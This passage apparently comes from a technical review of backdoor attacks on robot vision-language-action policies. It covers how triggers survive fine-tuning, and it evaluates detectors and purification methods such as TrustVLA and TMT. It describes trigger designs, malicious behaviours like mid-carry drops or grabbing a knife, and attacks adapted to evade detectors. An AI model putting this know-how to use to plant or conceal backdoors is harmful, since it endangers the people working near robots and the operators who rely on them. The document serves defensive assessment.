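| Franka, knock object over | 46.0 / 45.0 | 43.0 / 32.0 | 44.0 / 8.0 | 27.0 | 78.6 |
| Franka, cover with towel | 24.0 / 24.0 | 24.0 / 18.0 | 23.0 / 6.0 | 25.0 | 71.9 |
| Franka, pick into box | 18.0 / 18.0 | 17.0 / 7.0 | 18.0 / 2.0 | 57.7 | 88.9 |

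Two simpler attacks were even less effective on OpenVLA after clean fine-tuning. A BadNets-style attack averaged 7.8%, and one that trained the policy towards extreme wrong actions averaged 27.4%. Zhou and colleagues show the scores from before clean fine-tuning only in a chart, where the scores for the earlier attacks drop sharply after fine-tuning and the score for INFUSE stays high.

The OpenVLA results are very strong evidence that a backdoor can survive this kind of fine-tuning. *TrustVLA* independently repeated INFUSE and found that, after clean fine-tuning, the robot never completed its task when the trigger was present on any of the four suites, with 500 episodes per suite. Without the trigger, its success rate was between 92.6% and 98.0%, so an owner would have had little reason to suspect the model. The attack was easier to notice on π0.5, where the average success rate without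 the trigger was about six percentage points lower than the untampered model's.

The average of 79.8% on the real arm needs more careful interpretation, because the untampered policy completed only 29.3% of its runs. In the box task, the trigger had a clear effect, cutting success from 18% to 2%, but most runs would have failed without it, so an operator might not notice much difference.

Zhou and colleagues' plot of the hand's path shows that clean fine-tuning partly corrected the deviation. Further training might therefore turn a backdoor meant to make the robot do one particular thing into one that only makes it fail. The ASR would hardly change, because it measures only whether tasks fail.

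### Why the two papers disagree about BadVLA

The table compares the tests of BadVLA's backdoor on OpenVLA in the two papers.

| | *BadVLA* | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to plant the backdoor | One LIBERO suite | LIBERO-90 |
| Clean fine-tuning data | Another of the four suites | Each of the four suites |
| Length of clean fine-tuning | Not reported | Not given in the main text |
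| Parts updated by clean fine-tuning | Not reported | Not given in the main text |
| Trigger | Probably a pixel block | Apparently an object, such as a blue mug |
| Success with the trigger afterwards | 0% in every test | 54.0% to 67.8% |
| Average ASR | 93.3% | 31.7% |

Both papers use the same formula for success and the same final tasks, so these can't explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues may have fine-tuned for longer, which could have weakened the backdoor more. A mug's appearance in the image also varies more than an overlaid block's. Neither explanation seems likely to account for a difference this large, though longer fine-tuning is hard to rule out without the step counts.

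The best candidate explanation is which weights could change during the later fine-tuning. On OpenVLA, BadVLA plants its backdoor in the projector, then freezes the projector in its second stage. If the later fine-tuning also froze the projector, the projector couldn't change, and the test in effect repeated the second stage with different tasks. That would fit the results, since the robot never succeeded with the trigger present in any of the twelve tests. Zhou and colleagues criticise BadVLA for assuming that attackers can influence the user's fine-tuning, which suggests that they didn't freeze the projector when they simulated that fine-tuning.

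However, Zhou and colleagues also found the projector to be stable, meaning that its weights change little compared with those of the action head. BadVLA's first stage, which used 3,000 steps of low-rank training, may have changed the projector only slightly, and a later change of similar size could undo much of that. INFUSE changes far more of the network and trains the whole response to the trigger. Comparing the user's change to each module with the attacker's change to the same module would be more informative than comparing modules with one another.

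This explanation is still a guess. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same BadVLA policy on the same clean data for the same number of steps, freezing the projector in only one of them.

Even by Zhou and colleagues' figures, BadVLA remained harmful after clean fine-tuning. The trigger still lowered OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 92.4% to 54.0%.

### Compression, resets and pruning

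The BadVLA and INFUSE papers both tested their backdoors against JPEG compression and random noise, which change the policy's input but not its weights. At the strongest compression, the average attack success rate was still 97.7% for BadVLA and 87.5% for INFUSE. At the strongest noise, it was 94.1% for BadVLA and 91.5% for INFUSE. These results show that the backdoors don't depend on fine image detail, but they don't show whether the backdoors would survive further training.

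Resetting modules does change the weights, but results against INFUSE conflict. Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of modules with a method called ΔW auditing and still measured an attack success rate of 90.4%. When *TrustVLA* applied a method of the same name, also at 20%, task success with the trigger present recovered to 77.2% on LIBERO-Spatial and 61.4% on LIBERO-Object, but only 15.0% on LIBERO-10 and 1.0% on LIBERO-Goal. The outcome probably depends on which modules each version reset. The reset had almost no effect on BadVLA.

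Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean data rarely activate and then retrains the network. In *TrustVLA*'s tests it ruined normal performance, so those runs can't show whether a usable policy would have kept the backdoor.

### Adapters, reinforcement learning and full retraining

The fine-tuning tests in both attack papers used demonstrations. *BadVLA* and the main results of Zhou and colleagues don't include reinforcement learning, full retraining from a trusted model, or a comparison of adapter training with full fine-tuning, so their scores shouldn't be applied to those cases.

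BadVLA's second stage provides some evidence that a backdoor can survive adapter training. It trained LoRA adapters on clean data for 30,000 steps, with the projector frozen, and the backdoor remained. Adapter training also leaves the original weights unchanged, so a user who later removes the adapter, or replaces it with one for another task, gets the backdoored base model back.

Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for completing tasks in its own trial runs. If the trigger never appears in those runs, the reward does not train the policy to correct its response to the trigger, much as clean demonstrations don't. If the trigger does appear, every failure it causes lowers the reward, so training might weaken the backdoor.

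Retraining every weight from a trusted starting point would discard a backdoor that came with the base model. It wouldn't help if the demonstrations were poisoned, because training on them again could replant the backdoor.

### Measuring before and after adaptation

An assessor who suspects a particular trigger should test it before and after the user's fine-tuning. The base model may be unable to do the user's task before fine-tuning, like the BadVLA policies that scored zero on other suites, so the first test needs tasks the model can already complete. The assessor can also compare the predicted actions on stored images, or the internal features if the user plans to replace the action head.

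As a control, an untampered base model should go through the same fine-tuning. The assessor can then compare how much success drops for each policy, as in the test for plain failure.

For the fine-tuning itself, the record should include:

- the demonstrations, and whether anything resembling the trigger appears in them
- the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate
- which modules were frozen, which had adapters and which trained in full
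- how far each module moved, as a fraction of the original size of its weights
- the triggered success rate at several points during training

To measure how much each module changed, the assessor needs a saved copy of the original weights and needs to merge any adapters before comparing. A module that didn't change still contains whatever part of the backdoor it had before. A large change is less conclusive, because the weights may have changed in ways that don't affect the trigger. Testing the backdoor at several points during training shows whether its effect is still shrinking when training ends or has levelled off.

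If success with the trigger present returns to the control's level, fine-tuning has probably disabled that trigger for the tasks tested. The assessor should still try the trigger at other sizes and positions, and repeat the test after any later fine-tuning or adapter change. If nobody knows the trigger, this comparison can't be made, and a record of fine-tuning on clean data shouldn't count as proof that a backdoor is gone.

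## Detecting and removing a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place, so an assessor may want a defence aimed at the backdoor itself. Researchers first tried methods designed for image classifiers, but these methods have mostly failed on VLAs. Newer detectors monitor the policy's internal activity while the robot works.

### Defences borrowed from image classifiers

Compressing the camera image or adding noise to it should disable a trigger that depends on fine image detail, but *BadVLA*'s backdoor survived both. The strongest noise lowered its average attack success rate (ASR) slightly, to 94.1%, and even that small drop seems to come from runs without the trigger. On LIBERO-Object, for example, the noise cut clean success to 86.7%, compared with 98.3% for the untampered baseline, and

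$$\frac{86.7}{98.3} = 88.2\%$$

is exactly the reported ASR, as *BadVLA*'s formula gives when every triggered run fails. The noise harmed only the policy's normal work. *TrustVLA* repeated both defences with 500 episodes per suite, and the robot still never completed its task with the trigger present. Noise also lowered clean success on LIBERO-10 from 94.0% to 85.0%.

Image defences are even less likely to work against a joint-position trigger, because they leave the joint readings unchanged. In *State Backdoor*, the attack still had an ASR of 86% after images were compressed to 50% quality, while clean success dropped considerably. The paper also tested Semantic Shield, which steers a model's visual attention towards meaningful parts of the image during training, but the average ASR only fell from 90.0% to 89.7%.

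*State Backdoor* reports that its attack success rate stayed above 90% after fine-pruning removed up to 10% of the network, while clean performance fell as pruning increased. However, the paper describes removing neurons with large weights. Fine-pruning usually removes neurons that are rarely active in normal operation, on the assumption that the backdoor occupies them, so this result is weak evidence about the usual method.

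STRIP, an input-perturbation test, blends an image with many others and checks whether the predicted class changes. With a normal image it usually does, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the attacker's class. STRIP measures the variation by the entropy of the class probabilities $p_k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Detection methods that treat unusually low prediction entropy as a sign of a trigger are poorly suited to robot actions. An unchanging prediction is often correct, as when a gripper must stay closed throughout a carry. BadVLA's trigger also has no fixed target action, so predictions need not stay constant when it is present. Policies such as π0 don't produce class probabilities, so this entropy can't be computed for them.

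*TMT* adapted STRIP to OpenVLA-OFT, set its threshold using three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on others. STRIP detected 22.6% of triggered runs for BadVLA, 4.0% for GoBA and 0.8% for DropVLA. The GoBA result was low mainly because the threshold that suited the first three tasks didn't suit the others. A triggered GoBA run had a more suspicious score than a normal run in 94% of comparisons, and with all the tasks available for fitting, detection rose to 80.4%, with false alarms in 3.0% of normal runs. STRIP also has to run the policy several times per image, which took too long for the paper's real robot.

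### Trying to reconstruct the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the trained model. With an image classifier, the defender searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign many different images to one class. A robot policy outputs actions instead of image classes, so the defender has no such class to target.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TabVLA*, the first version of the DropVLA paper, propose comparing the suspect policy with a clean reference policy instead. The defender adds a pattern $\Delta$ to a camera image and adjusts it to make the two policies disagree as much as possible. With $a^{(b)}$ for the suspect policy's action, $a^{(c)}$ for the reference's and $d$ numbers in each action, the disagreement is

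$$D = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(a^{(b)}_j - a^{(c)}_j\right)^2$$

Extra penalties keep the pattern small, faint and compact. The defender also needs gradients that run from the actions back to the image. In the original OpenVLA, selecting a single bin for each number in the action blocks these gradients, so Xu and colleagues replace the selection with a weighted average over the bins. The policy they attacked, OpenVLA-OFT, already outputs continuous values.

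According to the abstract, this defence reconstructs triggers from the input stream to flag backdoor samples. But Xu and colleagues give no detection rate and report only that preliminary trials "did not yield stable, high-fidelity inversions". They leave open whether the problem lies in the engineering or the approach.

The objective may be part of the problem, because many patterns, including ordinary adversarial ones, could make two networks disagree, so the largest disagreement needn't reveal the trigger. The choice of image matters too, because DropVLA's backdoor acts only while the gripper is closed. A defender who already has a trustworthy policy for the same task could use that policy instead.

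### TrustVLA: finding and covering the responsible region

TrustVLA looks for a small region of the camera image that causes the abnormal behaviour, then paints over it. The defender needs access to the model's internal activity and some clean runs, but no examples of the trigger and no retraining.

It first measures uncertainty at each image patch in each layer. The language model's output layer normally turns an internal vector into a score $z_k$ for each of the $V$ entries in its vocabulary. TrustVLA applies that layer to the vector for each patch and computes

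$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{z_k}, \qquad U = \frac{V}{E+2V}$$

The uncertainty $U$ falls as the total evidence $E$ rises. In a clean image, $U$ varies across the scene. In the BadVLA and INFUSE attacks, the trigger made $U$ nearly uniform in late layers and unusually varied in early ones.

The detector computes a risk score $R$ that is higher when uncertainty is low, evidence is high and variation in the first layer is large. The paper emphasises uniform uncertainty, but its implementation uses the mean and minimum of $U$, so the score doesn't directly measure uniformity. The alarm threshold comes from clean runs alone.

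When $R$ exceeds the threshold, TrustVLA takes these steps:

1. It finds patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole, and groups them into candidate regions of up to 16 patches, about 6% of the image.
2. It masks each candidate in turn and recalculates $R$.
3. It accepts a region only if masking it brings $R$ back below the threshold, and prefers small regions that cause a large drop.
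4. It fills the chosen region to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no region passes, it reports a failure so that the robot can stop.

The masking test is important because attention also goes to ordinary task objects. In a separate test on BadVLA, 74.0% of triggered runs succeeded when regions were chosen by attention alone, compared with 88.4% with the full method.

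### What TrustVLA restored, and what it cost

The table gives task success on OpenVLA in per cent, with 500 episodes for each figure. Without the defence, every triggered run failed.

| Attack and suite | No trigger, undefended | No trigger, defended | Trigger, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 98.2 | 97.6 |
| BadVLA, LIBERO-Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 90.6 |
| BadVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 | 97.8 | 88.6 |
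| BadVLA, LIBERO-10 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 84.0 |
| INFUSE, LIBERO-Spatial | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| INFUSE, LIBERO-Object | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.4 |
| INFUSE, LIBERO-Goal | 95.8 | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| INFUSE, LIBERO-10 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 86.6 |

TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack. Success on clean runs fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the remaining failures on triggered runs came from choosing the wrong region to repair. When *TrustVLA* gave the repair step the true location of BadVLA's trigger, average success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

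The false-alarm rate may depend heavily on the number of clean runs used for calibration. In a separate test on stored measurements, it was 17.2% with five clean samples and 2.5% with 40. An assessor who records only a handful of episodes may therefore still get false alarms.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence. *TrustVLA* tested this by training two BadVLA policies to make the detector's measurements on triggered images resemble those on clean ones. On LIBERO-Spatial, the detector still caught all 50 triggered runs for each policy, with no false alarms in 50 clean runs. This is a small test, and the paper does not claim that the detector withstands attackers who also prevent the search from locating the trigger.

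With the defence running, the success rate of π0.5 under a triggered BadVLA attack rose from almost zero to 90.8% on LIBERO-Spatial, 90.2% on LIBERO-Object, 82.2% on LIBERO-Goal and 60.6% on LIBERO-10. The same backdoored policy, with neither trigger nor defence, scored 91.2%, 96.0%, 93.2% and 79.8%. The paper doesn't report how π0.5 performs with the defence but no trigger, so the defence's effect on its normal performance is unknown.

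The real-arm test also used π0.5 and BadVLA, with a purple wooden block as the trigger and 30 runs per condition. The tampered policy put strawberries in a bowl in 17 runs without the trigger, one with it, and 15 with both the trigger and TrustVLA. For stacking blocks, the counts were 28, one and 24. TrustVLA clearly helped, but it couldn't undo the drop in performance that tampering caused even without the trigger. An untampered policy completed the strawberry task in 26 runs.

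Monitoring took an average of 6 to 21 ms per prediction on clean runs, on top of just over 100 ms for the policy itself. On triggered runs, the average was 16 to 50 ms. These averages hide a longer pause, because the search for a region ran in only 3% to 8% of predictions. For BadVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, monitoring took 17.6 ms on clean runs, and the average with the trigger was 49.2 ms, with a search in 7.5% of predictions. Each search therefore took roughly

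$$\frac{49.2-17.6}{0.075} \approx 420\ \text{ms}$$

which is about as long as a whole eight-action chunk at 20 actions a second. In simulation the world can wait for the search, but a real arm would have to hold still or carry on with old commands.

### TMT: monitoring familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Any detector that learns what is normal may mistake a new task for an attack. *TMT* tries to avoid this by monitoring both the tokens that enter the language model and how they change from layer to layer. It learns from runs of the suspect policy that the defender believes are trigger-free.

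One network learns what ordinary input tokens look like, given the average of the tokens from the previous prediction. Its training resembles π0's flow matching, with tokens in place of actions. When it receives a token sequence $X$ with no noise added, its ideal output is $-X$, so the suspicion score is the error

$$s_M = \frac{\lVert X+f(X,0;c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

where $f$ is the network, $c$ is the average from the previous prediction, and $N$ and $d$ are the number of tokens and the length of each. The 0 means that there is no noise. A familiar sequence gives a small error.

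A second network predicts how the tokens should change between one layer and the next. TMT monitors this change at a single pair of layers and averages the errors of the worst-predicted tokens. It raises an alarm if either network's score exceeds its threshold. The defender sets each threshold using further normal runs.

The results for new tasks assume that the backdoor has already activated once on a familiar task and that TMT detected it. TMT needs such a run to choose which layers to compare. It flags the run using the input-token score, confirms it with the layer predictions, and then selects the pair of layers with the most abnormal change. A newly installed robot may never have had such a run.

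The main tests used OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-10, with three tasks for fitting and others for testing. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of triggered runs detected, then the percentage of normal runs with a false alarm. The delay is the average number of predictions between the trigger and the alarm, counting only runs where an alarm followed the trigger.

| Attack | TMT, all tasks familiar | TMT, new tasks | TMT's delay, new tasks | TrustVLA, new tasks |
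|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, white patch | 100 / 1.6 | 100 / 0.57 | 0 | 100 / 0.57 |
| GoBA, box with toxic label | 95.4 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.57 | 0.28 | 18.0 / 50.9 |
| DropVLA, red dot and "carefully" | 100 / 1.25 | 73.6 / 0 | 5.68 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

BadVLA is easy to detect because it is designed to push the features of triggered images far from normal. GoBA and DropVLA make the robot do things it also does in normal work, such as grasping an object or opening the gripper. TrustVLA fails on both, which is a serious limitation, although these figures come from a competing group's adaptation of the method. *TMT* also describes its comparison as post hoc, so an independent test with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

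Almost all of TMT's success on new tasks came from the layer predictions. The input-token score alone detected only 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs on those tasks, compared with 95.4% and 100% when all the tasks were familiar.

Even when detection succeeds against DropVLA, it comes too late. The alarm takes 5.68 predictions, or about 2.3 seconds at eight actions per prediction and 20 actions a second, by which time the object has already fallen, possibly onto someone's hand. GoBA needs many movements to complete its substitute task, so an alarm after 0.28 predictions, about 0.1 seconds, leaves plenty of time to stop the arm.

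In tests of GoBA on two other models, TMT detected 87.7% of triggered runs on π0.5 with no false alarms. On VLA-Adapter, it detected 83.3% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 0.67% of normal runs.

The real-robot test used GoBA and π0.5 on a WidowX arm. In the published example, an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot. TMT was trained on two tasks and tested on two others, with 30 runs per task. It detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms, but the test had perhaps 60 normal runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. Random network distillation, a general anomaly detector that used only the robot's state in this test, achieved the same result. It had detected only 0.57% of GoBA runs on new tasks in simulation, so the real tasks may just have been easier.

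### Purifying a policy when the trigger is known

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor without a clean reference policy. It starts with two copies of the backdoored policy, a frozen teacher and a student that will learn from it. The simulator runs two versions of the same scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher chooses its actions from the clean scene, and the robot carries out those actions in both. The student then learns to give the teacher's clean action for both images. If $o$ is the clean observation, $\tilde{o}$ the triggered one and $u$ the instruction, training minimises

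$$\lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(o,u)-\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,u)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(\tilde{o},u)-\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,u)\rVert^2$$

The first term preserves normal behaviour. The second term directly corrects the response to the trigger, which clean fine-tuning does not do. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed successfully on LIBERO-10.

| Attack | Before, no trigger | Before, trigger | After, no trigger | After, trigger |
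|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| GoBA | 95.0 | 0.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| DropVLA | 94.0 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 95.5 |

These results are very good, but the paper calls them preliminary. The method needs triggered observations, so the defender must already know the trigger well enough to reproduce it. The student starts from the tampered weights, so a second, undiscovered trigger could survive in it. The paper also doesn't report whether the original trigger still works at a different size or position. An assessor should test both changes before accepting a purified policy.

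### Limits that work without knowing the trigger

A separate program can check the policy's commands before they reach the motors. The check doesn't depend on why a command is wrong, so it works equally well whether the backdoor's trigger is a mug, a word or a joint position.

Before the gripper opens, the program can check that the object is over an approved place, that the hand is nearly still and that something is supporting the object's weight. This would block a release halfway through a carry. The conditions have to suit the task, since a robot that drops tins into a basket releases them without support. People also need a way to override the check, because a gripper that stays shut is dangerous if it has closed on someone's finger.

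The arm's controller can also enforce limits on speed, contact force and where the hand may go. These limits would stop a wild swing or a hard collision, but not a few millimetres of drift or a wrong object placed gently inside the permitted area. Catching a substituted task like GoBA's would require checking which object the robot has picked up, using a camera and software that don't depend on the policy.

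A human stop button is useful against slow attacks. It can't prevent a drop. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the object was about 15 cm above the table at release, and with gravity $g$ it would fall that height $h$ in

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.15}{9.8}} \approx 0.17\ \text{s}$$

which is less time than most people need to notice the drop and press a button. For anything hot, sharp or heavy, the gripper check and an empty area under the arm's path are better protection.

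### False alarms at 200 episodes a day

Suppose that a robot performs 200 episodes a day, that the trigger appears in one episode in 1,000, and that the detector performs as TMT did on new tasks with GoBA. On an average day, it would produce

$$200\times 0.001\times 0.834 \approx 0.17 \quad\text{true alarms}$$

$$200\times 0.999\times 0.0857 \approx 17 \quad\text{false alarms}$$

Every six days, the operator would get roughly 100 false alarms and one true one, and would probably have stopped paying attention by the time the true one came.

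To keep false alarms down to one a month, a detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 6,000 episodes. Showing that it is this reliable takes about 18,000 normal episodes without an alarm, or three months of this robot's work. TrustVLA had no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack, which is encouraging but still compatible with a rate of 0.15%, or one false alarm every three or four days.

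### Which defence to use, and in what order

No published detector covers every kind of trigger, so the choice depends partly on what the provenance record suggests an attacker could have used.

| Defence | Triggers it could cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compression or noise | Marks that depend on fine image detail | Blocks and mugs still work, and words and joint positions are unaffected |
| TrustVLA | A small, separate region of the camera image | Words, joint positions, changes to the whole image, and task objects that it can't paint over |
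| TMT | In principle, anything that changes the tokens it monitors | No results for joint positions or for words alone |
| Purification | Any trigger the defender can reproduce | Unknown triggers |
| Checks on commands | Any trigger | Harmful actions that stay within the limits |

TrustVLA might detect the effects of a joint-position trigger inside the model, but painting over part of the image couldn't remove the trigger. The robot would have to stop or return to its normal starting pose.

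A reasonable order is:

1. Put the gripper check and the limits on force, speed and workspace in place first. If they work in tests, the assessor can say that the robot won't make those particular movements, whether or not the policy has a backdoor.
2. Run the detector on the robot's own normal tasks, including new objects and lighting, without letting it stop the arm. This gives a false-alarm rate for that robot, which is more useful than a published one.
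3. Test the detector on a copy of the policy with a known backdoor of each kind that matters. The assessor can then say which attacks it caught and how quickly. If it raises no alarms in normal use, this means only that it found no activation, since the trigger may never have appeared.
4. After an alarm, stop the robot and save the images, instruction, joint readings and predicted actions. Then recreate the scene with an untampered policy. The alarm alone shows that something unusual happened inside the model. Even if covering part of the image restores normal behaviour, the cause could be an adversarial patch.
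5. If the comparison confirms a backdoor, replace the policy with one trained from trusted weights and data. If that isn't possible, purify it and repeat the trigger tests. Success then justifies saying that the known trigger no longer works under the conditions tested, but not that the policy is free of backdoors.
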